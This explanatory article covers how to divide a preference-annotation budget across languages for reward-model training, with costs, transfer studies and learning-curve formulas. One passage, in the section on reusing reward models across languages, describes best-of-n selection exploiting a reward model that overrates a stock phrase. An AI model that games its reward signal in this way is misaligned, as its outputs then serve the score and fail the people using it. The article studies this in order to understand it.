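# How to divide a preference-annotation budget among many languages

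## What is a preference-annotation budget, and why must it be divided among languages?

A preference-annotation budget is the money a language model developer sets aside to pay people to compare answers. A language model is a program that continues text, and it is first trained to predict the next word in very large collections of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. So developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

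People have made most of these choices in English, but the models answer users in dozens of languages. Only some of what a model learns from English comparisons carries over to Finnish or Tamil. A developer who can afford, say, 50,000 comparisons therefore has to decide how many to buy in each language.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer an annotator chose. For example, a user asks for a polite way to decline a wedding invitation. One answer is a warm three-line note, the other is a page of etiquette advice, and the annotator picks the note.

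A model produces too many answers during training for annotators to judge them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a prompt p and an answer a, that number is the score r(p, a), which should be higher for answers that people like better.

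The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, known as the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the annotator chose a, the loss for that pair (the quantity that training pushes down) is minus the natural logarithm of this probability:

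loss = −log σ(r(p, a) − r(p, b))

Suppose the reward model gives the short note a score of 1.2 and the page of etiquette 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the model would give the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

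Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss normally does not compare a Finnish answer with an English one. An English pair affects accuracy in Finnish only through parameters that the two languages share, because the underlying language model was trained on text in both before annotation began. Accuracy gained in one language from training data in another is called cross-lingual transfer.

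Accuracy here means reward accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs kept out of training) in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 counts as correct, and so would one with 0.41 and 0.40. A model that orders 820 of 1,000 held-out Finnish pairs as the annotators did has a reward accuracy of 82% in Finnish, while random guessing would average 50%.

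A perfect score is not a realistic target, because the labels are noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five widely used open preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from the reward model's own errors, so it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, but it suggests that many pairs are close calls. These datasets are used mainly for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. This method needs the same kind of data, so a developer who uses it must also decide how to divide the annotation budget among languages.

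### Native, translated and machine-labelled pairs

The most direct way to spend the budget is to buy native preference data, for which speakers of a language write the prompts and judge the answers in that language. Every other kind of data the budget can buy is a cheaper substitute for this.

Translated preference data is made from pairs of answers that someone has already judged, usually in English. Software translates the prompt and both answers, and the developer keeps the original label, so one English judgement can serve any number of languages for little more than the cost of running the software. But the annotator judged only the English text. Korean verb endings, for example, mark how polite the speaker is being to the listener. If the software puts the warm note in the wrong register, a Korean reader may well prefer the page of etiquette, which would make the label wrong.

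A developer can also have a language model judge the answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists humans and language models as alternative sources of preferences, and some projects automate nearly everything. For *M-Prometheus* (2025), a family of multilingual judge models, the developers prompted Anthropic's Sonnet to write instructions, candidate answers of deliberately varying quality, and feedback on those answers. They produced 10,000 directly scored samples and 10,000 pairwise comparisons for each language, including five languages other than English.

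Machine labels carry the labeller's own errors and biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that GPT-4, which labelled several popular English sets, scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and tends to favour its own answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and better labellers exist now, but RewardBench is an English test, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model judges answers in Tamil.

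Developers also combine human and machine labels. *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese project, collected 27,861 real instructions, had people annotate some of the answers, and trained a reward model on those human labels. It then used the reward model to filter a larger set of labels from GPT-4o. In an arrangement like this, part of the money spent on native speakers' judgements goes toward checking the cheaper machine labels.

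### What a native judgement costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the price of a pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for work that took between ten seconds and five minutes. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 14,000 to 100,000 pairs.

Much of the spread comes from how carefully people do the work. Wang and colleagues required three to five independent annotators for every pair, and each wrote a one- or two-sentence justification. They dropped any pair that one annotator marked as having no valid answer, along with pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely, so they paid for some judgements that never reached the training set. For the multilingual part, they also required annotators to be fluent in the language and hired a separate vendor. A developer who adds a language pays something like this vendor cost whether the order is for 200 pairs or 20,000.

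Wages account for most of the difference in annotation cost between languages, and job advertisements show roughly what those wages are. Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, recruits freelancers whose tasks include ranking a model's answers. Its undated posting *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer* offers up to $5.50 an hour, and *Fluent in Gujarati?*, also for people in India, offers up to $7.50. *Fluent in Finnish?*, for people in Finland, offers up to $30, and *Your Korean Conversational Skills Earn $31/hr While Shaping How AI Speaks Tomorrow*, for South Korea, offers up to $31.

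The table converts these ceilings into a labour cost per pair, assuming three annotators each spend two minutes on a pair. This cost excludes recruitment, checking and the vendor's margin.

| Language (country) | Highest advertised pay per hour | Labour cost per pair | Pairs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil (India) | $5.50 | $0.55 | about 18,200 |
| Gujarati (India) | $7.50 | $0.75 | about 13,300 |
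| Finnish (Finland) | $30.00 | $3.00 | about 3,300 |
| Korean (South Korea) | $31.00 | $3.10 | about 3,200 |

These rates are advertised maximums, and the jobs differ. The Finnish job calls for knowledge of science and technology, which probably raises the rate. Even so, a fivefold difference is too large to ignore when dividing a budget.

The price of annotation depends heavily on where a language's speakers live and how a project finds them, so the table is not a price list for languages. The *CARE* (2025) project, which built preference data about cultural knowledge, paid its native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese annotators the same $18 an hour; most of them were international students. Scarcity also affects the price. AFP reports that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, but that Outlier lists work for experts in Malay among jobs that pay $30 to $50 an hour. A developer needs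 quotes for the specific languages it plans to cover, because guesses based on national income could be badly wrong.

### The languages of existing preference data

Developers can start from existing preference data, but most of it is in English. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to identify the language of each sample in the five open datasets they studied. Most of the datasets are 96–99% English. The exception, TuluDPO, is about 12% non-English, but most of that is French and German, which already have plenty of data.

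Djuhera and colleagues left language out of their recipe for selecting good data because they found no significant correlation between it and performance after training. But the benchmarks they compared, such as MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, are in English. It is unsurprising that a few per cent of French data made no difference to these scores, which do not measure accuracy in French.

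Preference data collected from the public can cover more languages, but the coverage is still uneven. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. One release of its votes, Arena 140k, spans 126 languages. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *MR3* that it is about 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese, which leaves roughly a quarter of the votes for the other 122 languages. Polish, with about forty million speakers, has twice as many votes as Chinese, which has far more speakers. These proportions depend on who happened to visit the website, and nobody chose them with accuracy in mind.

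Anugraha and colleagues filtered the Arena votes down to about 20,000 examples to train their own reward models, and grouped them by how much digital text each language has, from class 0 (almost none) to class 5. The eight languages in class 5 supplied 15,426 examples. The 21 languages in classes 0 to 2 supplied 33 in total, most with one or two each. The filter kept only examples that a large model judged correctly and a smaller one got wrong at least once. This probably removed more examples from languages that both models handle badly, so the raw votes may be a little less lopsided. Either way, a language with two examples counts as covered but has practically no training data.

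Paid collection has done little to correct this. In the set from Wang and colleagues, 8,063 of the 40,476 pairs belong to the multilingual part. The developer paid for native judgements in 13 languages but divided the pairs in proportion to each language's presence in an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. As a result, Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2.1%, or about 170 pairs.

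### The allocation problem

The decision can be written in symbols. Number the languages from 1 to L. For each language l, the developer chooses x_l, the number of preference pairs to buy, at a cost of c_l per pair. With a total budget of B, the choice has to satisfy

c_1·x_1 + c_2·x_2 + … + c_L·x_L ≤ B, with every x_l at least 0

Let A_l be the resulting reward accuracy in language l. Because of cross-lingual transfer, a pair bought in one language can raise accuracy in all of them, so A_l depends on the whole list of purchases (x_1, …, x_L) and not only on x_l. Without transfer, each language would have its own learning curve relating accuracy to the number of training pairs, and the developer could compare these curves.

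The developer wants the accuracies to be as high as possible, but someone has to decide how to combine the L accuracies into one number. No formula can settle that choice, because it is a judgement about whom the model is for. Suppose one split gives two languages accuracies of 90% and 60%, and another gives them 78% and 70%. The first split has the higher plain average, 75% to 74%. A developer who cares about the worst-served language would choose the second, because its lower accuracy is 70% rather than 60%. Weighting each language by its number of users could favour either split.

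This notation also simplifies the problem. A constant c_l ignores the cost of starting annotation in a new language. Counting pairs treats them all as equally informative, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a carefully built starting set. B must also cover test pairs, because the developer needs them to measure each A_l.

One simple answer already in use is to buy all the annotations in English, which is roughly what the makers of most open preference sets have done. This would be right if each gain in English carried over in full to every other language, but it doesn't. Anugraha and colleagues note that existing reward models still do worse outside English.

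The other answer is an even split, with the same number of pairs for every language. *M-Prometheus* follows this rule with its machine-made data. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's public arena for comparing models, has a similar plan to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language it adds. Buying the same number of pairs in each language means spending unequal amounts. Across the four languages in the table, $10,000 would buy about 1,350 pairs each, with about 42% of the money going to Korean and 7% to Tamil. An even split would be right under the strong assumptions that nothing transferred between languages and that they all had the same price, importance and learning curve.

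When transfer is partial, spending everything on English and splitting the budget evenly fail for different reasons. In an invented example, ten languages are equally important and their pairs cost the same. An early English pair adds one unit of accuracy in English and 0.6 in each of the other nine languages, for a total of 6.4. A Finnish pair adds one unit in Finnish and 0.1 in each of the others, for a total of 1.9. The first money should go to English, and an even split would waste most of it. But returns diminish, and after enough English pairs, the next one adds only a tenth as much as the first, or 0.64 units in total. If Finnish pairs still contain information about Finnish that English pairs lack, they are now the better purchase. When to switch, and whether to switch at all for a given language, depends on how well English data transfers to that language and how steeply accuracy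 rises with data in the language itself.

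## How accurate is a reward model in a language whose preferences it has never seen?

A good recent reward model trained only on English preference pairs picks the better answer about 88% of the time in other languages, at least on tests translated from English. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports this average for an eight-billion-parameter model over 23 languages. In 2024, the best reward model of that size scored 76% on the same test.

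Zero-shot accuracy is a reward model's accuracy in a language when its training included no preference pairs from that language. In Finnish, for example, it is the accuracy a developer gets before paying any Finnish annotators, which is the starting point of the Finnish learning curve. The English gap is the model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in the other language, measured on comparable pairs. A large gap suggests that native annotation would help a lot, but some of the gap may come from badly translated test pairs or from a base model trained on little text in the language. More preference data would not fix the translations and might do little to make up for the missing text.

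### Human judgements from another language

Most research on transfer uses translated data, but Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used human judgements of text in several languages in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model on judgements in one language (the source) and used it to improve a language model's answers in another (the target).

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers (64 in these experiments) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

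The summarisation experiments used Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each rating marks a single summary as good or bad rather than comparing a pair, so accuracy here means the share of held-out summaries that the reward model classifies correctly. The dialogue experiments used OpenAssistant, in which people compared chat answers, and kept the three languages with the most data: English, Spanish and Russian. In both datasets, annotators read the text in the language itself, so their labels are close to native preference data.

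The table compares the summarisation results of the English reward model with those of the one trained in the target language. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L, a large Google model acting as judge, preferred the summary chosen by best-of-n to one from the unimproved model.

| Target language | Accuracy, same-language reward model | Accuracy, English reward model | Win rate, same-language | Win rate, English |
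|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 62.2% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 72.3% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 66.3% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 73.2% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The same-language models were 4 to 9 points more accurate than the English model in German, Spanish and Turkish, and about as accurate in Russian and Vietnamese. They were trained on only 7,679 to 8,741 ratings each, while the English model was trained on 14,031. A rating in the target language therefore contributed more to accuracy than an English one.

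But measured by win rate, the English reward model led to better summaries in all five languages, and it did so again when GPT-4 was the judge.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a same-language reward model is easier to exploit. Suppose the Spanish reward model overrates a stock phrase that appeared in many good summaries. Among 64 Spanish candidates, some will contain the phrase, and best-of-n will pick one of them. The English reward model has similar quirks, but they concern English words, which rarely appear in Spanish summaries. The direct evidence for this is thin, because a model that only counts words explained nearly as much of the variance in scores when reward models scored text in another language (63%) as when they scored text in their own (65%).

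Human comparisons of Spanish summaries were also inconclusive. The Spanish reward model did slightly better with best-of-n (69.0% against 67.4%), and the English one did slightly better with reinforcement learning (65.9% against 62.7%). These figures come from 100 and 250 comparisons, so both differences could easily be chance. Native ratings seem to have produced a more accurate reward model, but the extra accuracy did not clearly lead to better summaries.

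The dialogue results are harder to interpret because the amounts of training data differ. The English reward model reached 76.3% in Russian, against 64.4% for the Russian one, but it had 22,076 training pairs and the Russian model had 2,627. In Spanish the two were almost level, at 68.4% and 67.8%, and neither was much more accurate than a rule based only on answer length, which scored 68.1%.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict which source language would work best. English was the best source most often, and a source that worked well for one target usually worked well for others. Similarity between languages did little to predict the best source. Under reinforcement learning, for example, the Vietnamese reward model improved English summaries the most. They tested 123 features of grammar and sound, and none reliably predicted transfer. Pooling English and German ratings gave no noticeable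 improvement over English alone.

### English pairs against their machine translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, controlled the amount of data by giving every language the same pairs. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five existing datasets, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They used two multilingual base models with three billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and tested the results on machine translations of RewardBench.

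The English-trained Llama model had a higher average accuracy than the model trained on translations into the test language in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. The table shows the English-trained model's accuracy, with the other model's in parentheses. Chat-Hard contains chat pairs in which the better answer is harder to spot.

| Test language | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
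|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.5 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Spanish | 86.3 (79.1) | 69.3 (67.3) | 89.3 (88.0) | 72.4 (65.5) | 79.3 (75.0) |
| Italian | 83.0 (75.4) | 69.3 (62.5) | 88.7 (88.5) | 75.1 (65.7) | 79.0 (73.0) |
| Korean | 69.8 (69.6) | 59.4 (58.8) | 84.3 (80.9) | 73.0 (60.1) | 71.6 (67.3) |
| Chinese | 54.7 (68.7) | 64.0 (59.9) | 82.6 (81.2) | 79.3 (52.6) | 70.2 (65.6) |

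The averages hide large differences between task categories, above all in Chinese. English training raised Chinese accuracy by 26.7 points in reasoning but lowered it by 14.0 in chat, to 54.7%, which is not far above guessing. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, gaining 16.9 points in reasoning and losing 11.1 in chat.

Most of English training's overall advantage disappeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. English training was 0.9 points worse than translated training in Spanish and at most 1.1 points better in the other languages. The problem with Chinese chat remained, at 12.9 points. A developer using a bigger base model therefore can't count on English pairs beating translated ones, and has reason to check chat performance.

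Hong and colleagues also used the 3B reward models to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With GPT-4o as judge, the English reward model did better than the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and the two tied in Chinese. This agrees with the summarisation win rates, though it again relies on a language model to judge non-English text.

### Why English training might carry over

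A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. A reward model calculates its score from the last hidden state, and reward training changes how the model produces these states. Hong and colleagues argue that reward training in English changes the hidden states the least, so the reward model keeps more of what the base model learned about other languages.

To measure this, they took a passage that exists in five languages and recorded the last hidden state for each version. They stacked the five lists of numbers as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, σ_1 to σ_5, from largest to smallest. These describe how far the rows spread out in different directions. The measure is the share of the largest one:

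f = σ_1 / (σ_1 + σ_2 + σ_3 + σ_4 + σ_5)

If all five hidden states point in the same direction, the other singular values are zero and f is 1. If they have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, f is 0.2.

For two languages, if the hidden states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their singular values are √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so f is about 0.75. If training raised the similarity to 0.95, f would rise to about 0.86. A rise in f therefore means that the model represents the two language versions more alike.

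Training on English changed f least from its value in the base model, and training on Korean changed it most, towards more uniform states. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama also did worse than Qwen when trained on translated data.

This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a pattern across five training languages and two base models. The measure tracks how similar the five versions have become, but some similarity is presumably necessary for what a model learns in English to apply in Korean. Hong and colleagues don't show that a reward model needs the information lost in this process.

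A simpler explanation is that only the English version was untranslated. Machine-translated answers contain mistakes and odd phrasing, and learning to rank them might disturb a model whatever the language. Translating pairs originally written in Korean into English could separate the two explanations. If English training still disturbed the model less, the language would be the cause.

### What the comparison leaves out

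Hong and colleagues' results support buying English data over translating it, at least for small models. But the team did not train on any native Korean, Chinese, Spanish or Italian pairs, so the results do not show that an English judgement is worth more than a native one. The Seahorse accuracies suggest that native judgements are worth more.

Their full results give another reason to suspect the translations. With both 3B base models, reward models trained on Spanish or Italian translations beat the Korean-trained model on the Korean test and the Chinese-trained model on the Chinese test. On the Chinese test, for example, the Spanish-trained Llama model scored 68.8% and the Chinese-trained one 65.6%. Poor translations into Korean and Chinese would explain this surprising result, but so would the account based on hidden states.

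Wu and colleagues tested the effect of translation more directly. They translated the ratings data into each target language, trained a reward model on the translated data, and compared it with the source-language reward model. Over 30 language pairs, the average win rate was 57.5% with translation and 58.8% without. Translation brought no benefit here and may have done slight harm.

Translated tests also make it hard to compare accuracy across languages. The Llama model trained on Korean translations scored 67.3% on the Korean test but 79.6% on the English one, although it was trained on no English preference pairs. A lack of Korean preference data can't explain that 12-point difference. Either the base model understands English better, or translation has damaged the Korean test, or both.

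The reasoning scores look especially doubtful. The English-trained Llama model lost 16 to 23 points in reasoning outside English, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues ran on the same tests, lost 19 to 24. RewardBench's reasoning pairs consist of mathematics and computer code, and translation software can easily break code. If that happened here, the scores understate how well reasoning transfers.

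### The English gap across 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and having people check the translations. They removed prompts that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and some coding tasks that were hard to translate. About 2,870 preference pairs per language remained. Half test reasoning, about a quarter test safety, and the rest test chat.

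They ran about two dozen models of three types. Classifier reward models output a score, like the reward models described so far. Generative reward models are language models that read both answers and pick the better one. The third type is models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, whose word probabilities serve as scores.

All the models did worse outside English. Generative models lost about 3 points on average, and the other two types lost more than 8. The worst losses were above 13 points. Models that did well in English also tended to do well in other languages, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores.

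The ten best models lost an average of about 6 points in each of chat, Chat-Hard and safety, and about 2 in reasoning. The small loss in reasoning strengthens the suspicion about the reasoning tests that Hong and colleagues used. In chat, the type of model mattered most. The seven generative models lost less than 3 points each, while the other three lost between 10 and 21. In safety, one of those three lost 3 points and the other two lost about 12.

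Gureja and colleagues found that reward models were more accurate in languages with more digital text and in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Across the 23 models in their full results, accuracy averages about 70% for Portuguese, French and Spanish, and 64–65% for Persian, Hebrew, Hindi and Greek. Persian, Hindi and Portuguese are all Indo-European languages in class 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of digital resources, so neither family nor class explains why accuracy is higher in Portuguese. Script may be part of the cause, or the classes may be too broad to reflect how much Persian text a model was trained on.

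The better models barely showed this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.9% in Portuguese and 81.9% in Persian, while Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier reward model, scored 75.2% and 57.7%. Whether a developer needs native Persian data could therefore depend as much on the base model as on the language.

None of this covers languages with very little digital text, because Gureja and colleagues rate their languages as either high- or mid-resource.

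Part of the measured gap comes from the test's translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model, the same reward models scored 1 to 3 points lower. Google's translations aren't perfect either, so the true gap is probably a little smaller than the reported one.

To check whether the English labels still held after translation, Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. The speakers agreed with the original English label in 80–87% of cases at first, and in 94–98% after the researchers cleaned the data. The later figures are not an independent check, because the cleaning included changing some labels after talking to the annotators.

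Most of the disagreements concerned safety, where annotators preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. In a second, smaller check, members of the research team judged 50 pairs in Indonesian and Spanish. In one Indonesian example, a user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One answer refuses to discuss it and the other warns of serious complications and death. English speakers could also disagree about that pair, but none judged the same sample, so these checks can't separate a difference between languages from ordinary disagreement about when a model should refuse.

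### Scores of newer models

The 2024 accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues ran three newer models on M-RewardBench, and the table compares them with two of the best models from the original study.

| Model | Type | Tested | Average over 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Generative | 2026 | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier, English pairs only | 2026 | 88.2% |
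| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 2024 | 83.5% |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | Generative | 2026 | 78.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 2024 | 76.2% |

The Skywork model is the most relevant to an annotation budget. It is the same size as URM and scores 12 points higher. Its preference pairs were all in English, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on text in many languages. Better base models and better English pairs can therefore raise accuracy in other languages substantially without any native judgements. If a developer buys native pairs to correct a weakness in today's base model, the next base model may not have that weakness.

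Zhang and colleagues give separate scores for six languages (German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese), and the Skywork model scores between 90.2% and 91.3% in all of them. The other 17 languages must average about 87.3%, and some are presumably well below that. They don't give an English score, so the current gap with English is unknown, but even a perfect English score would make the average gap just under 12 points. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so developers may have tuned their models towards it, in which case accuracy on new prompts would be lower.

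The larger limitation is that all these figures come from translated English conversations. MM-Eval covers far more languages than M-RewardBench, with one subset in 122 languages according to Anugraha and colleagues, but wider coverage alone doesn't show whether a model agrees with native speakers.

*MENLO* (2025), from Meta, comes closer to testing that. It contains 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, with human labels for how far an answer reads as if a native speaker had written it. Language models that judged the answers without training on this data did worse than human annotators. Training on it improved them substantially, but they still differed from human annotators. These judges are not English-trained classifiers, so the result doesn't directly measure the zero-shot accuracy of the kind of reward model discussed here. But it suggests that a model can score well on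 translated tests and still be worse at judging whether an answer sounds right.

### Which judgements to buy in English

Reasoning is the easiest category to leave to English annotators. A wrong step in a proof is wrong in any language, and the loss on the more carefully prepared test was only about 2 points. Native speakers' time is better spent on other categories, unless a developer finds that its reward model does badly on mathematics questions in a particular language.

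Safety also transfers fairly well, though less dependably. The English-trained Llama model lost 1 to 2 points on safety in Spanish and Italian, and 6 to 8 in Korean and Chinese. In all four languages, it still beat the models trained on translations. But two models lost 12 points on M-RewardBench, so a developer should test safety in each language before relying on English pairs. Tests that use translated prompts also can't measure how a reward model handles a local slur or a question about local law.

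The case for collecting judgements from native speakers is strongest for chat. Reward models that output a score had their largest drops in accuracy on chat, including the near-random result in Chinese. Tone is one likely reason, because English preference pairs contain no information about choices such as which Korean verb ending to use.

The case for weaker transfer on local facts and customs rests more on reasoning than on measurement. M-RewardBench doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences, as Gureja and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer when the quality of an answer depends on culture, but they didn't test this. An English-only preference set may contain no questions about how to address a Finnish tax office, and a reward model trained on it would have to rely on whatever the base model had learned.

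The mix of prompts can therefore matter as much as the number of pairs. At the labour costs worked out earlier, $10,000 buys about 3,200 Korean pairs. If the developer copied RewardBench's proportions, about 1,600 of them would be mathematics and code, and fewer than 800 would be chat. If the developer instead asked Korean speakers to write and judge everyday requests, most of the money would go to the kinds of prompts where English pairs help least.

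An English-trained reward model already scores around 91% in Italian on translated pairs, so the main reason to buy Italian judgements is to cover the tone and local knowledge that those pairs miss. Persian or Hindi may have more to gain overall, but a low zero-shot score is not enough to justify a large order. The Llama model trained on 86,000 translated Korean pairs still scored 12 points higher in English than in Korean. Before committing most of a budget to one language, a developer should buy a small batch of native pairs and see whether accuracy rises.

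## How fast does accuracy rise with preference data in the language itself?

Searches have turned up no study that plots reward accuracy against the number of native preference pairs in several languages, though one may exist. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*. They trained models on 100, several thousand and 40,000 pairs in the same language. But the pairs were not native, and the main results measure the quality of the trained models' answers, not how accurately a reward model ranks answers.

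A developer therefore has to assume a shape for the learning curve and check it against its own data. The usual assumption in machine learning is a power law, under which accuracy rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

### The share of the English gap closed

A gain of two points means more in a language that trails English by four points than in one that trails by fifteen. To compare languages, a developer can divide the gain from n native pairs by the English gap that existed before it bought any:

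share closed = (A(n) − A(0)) / (A_English − A(0))

A(n) is the reward model's accuracy in the language after training on n native pairs, A(0) is its zero-shot accuracy, and A_English is its accuracy in English, which stays fixed. If Finnish rises from 75% to 79% while English is at 85%, the native pairs have closed 40% of the gap. The share can exceed 100% because a reward model can become more accurate in Finnish than in English.

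The share of the gap closed is an unreliable measure when the gap is small, as it often is on translated tests. Anugraha and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scores 88.0% on the English RewardBench and averages 84.5% on its translated version, M-RewardBench. With a gap of only 3.5 points, a one-point measurement error changes the share closed by almost 30 percentage points. A small gap on translated tests may also understate what is left to learn, because the same model scores only 68.8% on IndoPref, a set of Indonesian preferences with no English counterpart.

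### A formula for the learning curve

A convenient formula for the error rate, which is one minus reward accuracy, is

error(n) = e + k·(n + n0)^(−b)

The constant e is the error that would remain with unlimited native data, because annotators disagree and the base model has limits. The exponent b sets how steeply the rest of the error falls, and k sets its size. The constant n0 is the value of transfer measured in native pairs. If n0 = 1,000 for Finnish, a reward model trained on no Finnish pairs is as accurate as one trained on 1,000 Finnish pairs without transfer.

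In an invented example, e = 0.10, k = 1, b = 0.3 and n0 = 1,000, and English accuracy is 85%. Zero-shot error is 0.10 + 1,000^(−0.3), or about 0.226, so zero-shot accuracy is 77.4%, which is 7.6 points below English. The table shows the effect of buying native pairs. Its labour costs use the Korean rate calculated earlier, $3.10 per pair.

| Native pairs | Accuracy | Share of gap closed | Labour cost |
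|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 0% | $0 |
| 1,000 | 79.8% | 31% | $3,100 |
| 4,000 | 82.2% | 64% | $12,400 |
| 9,000 | 83.7% | 83% | $27,900 |
| about 20,700 | 85.0% | 100% | about $64,200 |

Closing the last 17% of the gap costs more than closing the first 83%. With b = 0.3, halving the part of the error above e takes about ten times as much data, counting n0 as data. The marginal gain, the accuracy added by one more pair, is

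marginal gain = b·k·(n + n0)^(−b−1)

In the example, this is about 0.004 percentage points for the first pair and a twentieth of that after 9,000 pairs.

A larger n0 raises zero-shot accuracy, but it also means that the first native pairs add less. The next table changes only n0.

| n0 | Zero-shot accuracy | Gain from the first 1,000 native pairs | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.9% | 7.3 points | 52% |
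| 1,000 | 77.4% | 2.4 points | 31% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 0.5 points | 16% |

The first 1,000 native pairs raise accuracy by less than a quarter as much when n0 is 4,000 as when it is 1,000, because the model has already learned more of what they would teach it. A developer that buys more English data or switches to a better base model therefore gains less from its next Finnish pairs.

The constant n0 also gives a rough estimate of how many English pairs one pair in another language is worth. If 50,000 English pairs produced an n0 of 1,000 for Finnish, one Finnish pair would be worth 50 English pairs for accuracy in Finnish. This estimate overstates the value of the English pairs, because some of n0 comes from the base model's pretraining text.

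### Measuring transfer as an amount of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues introduced the idea of expressing transfer as an amount of data. They studied computer code, not preferences. They trained some models on Python from scratch, and others of the same size on ordinary text first and then on Python. They used the term "effective data transferred" for the extra Python a from-scratch model would have needed to predict Python as well as a model trained on text first.

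In one case, a model with 40 million parameters had trained on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. The text was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the model had actually seen. Across models of many sizes, the results fitted a simple formula as long as Python was scarce:

D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used in training, and N is the number of parameters. This k is different from the k in the learning curve. For transfer from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

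Since β is positive, transfer helps a larger model more. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplied D_T by about 2.4. If preferences behave similarly, an n0 measured on a small model will be too low for the large model the developer plans to release, and native pairs will look more valuable than they are.

In the formula, D_T also grows with the amount of Python data, whereas n0 in the learning curve is a constant. The difference hardly matters for typical annotation budgets. Suppose n0 is 1,000 when a developer has 1,000 native pairs and then grows with the same exponent of 0.18. At 9,000 pairs it would be about 1,490, which would raise accuracy in the invented example by less than 0.1 points. A constant is also easier to use at the start of the curve. Hernandez and colleagues' formula gives zero transfer when there is no Python data, so they had to treat the zero-shot case as training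 on a single character.

Transfer can also do harm, which means the effective data transferred can be negative. When Python data was plentiful, small models trained on text before Python ended up worse than models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, on the theory that earlier training leaves a model less able to adapt. They did not determine whether large models behave this way. Few developers will buy enough native preference pairs for this to matter.

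English pairs probably can't raise n0 without limit either. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a formula that includes both the amount of earlier training and the number of target-task examples, and uses it to estimate the most that earlier training could contribute, which it calls the transfer gap. The same method could show whether a developer should buy more English or more Finnish pairs, but someone would first have to fit the formula to preference data.

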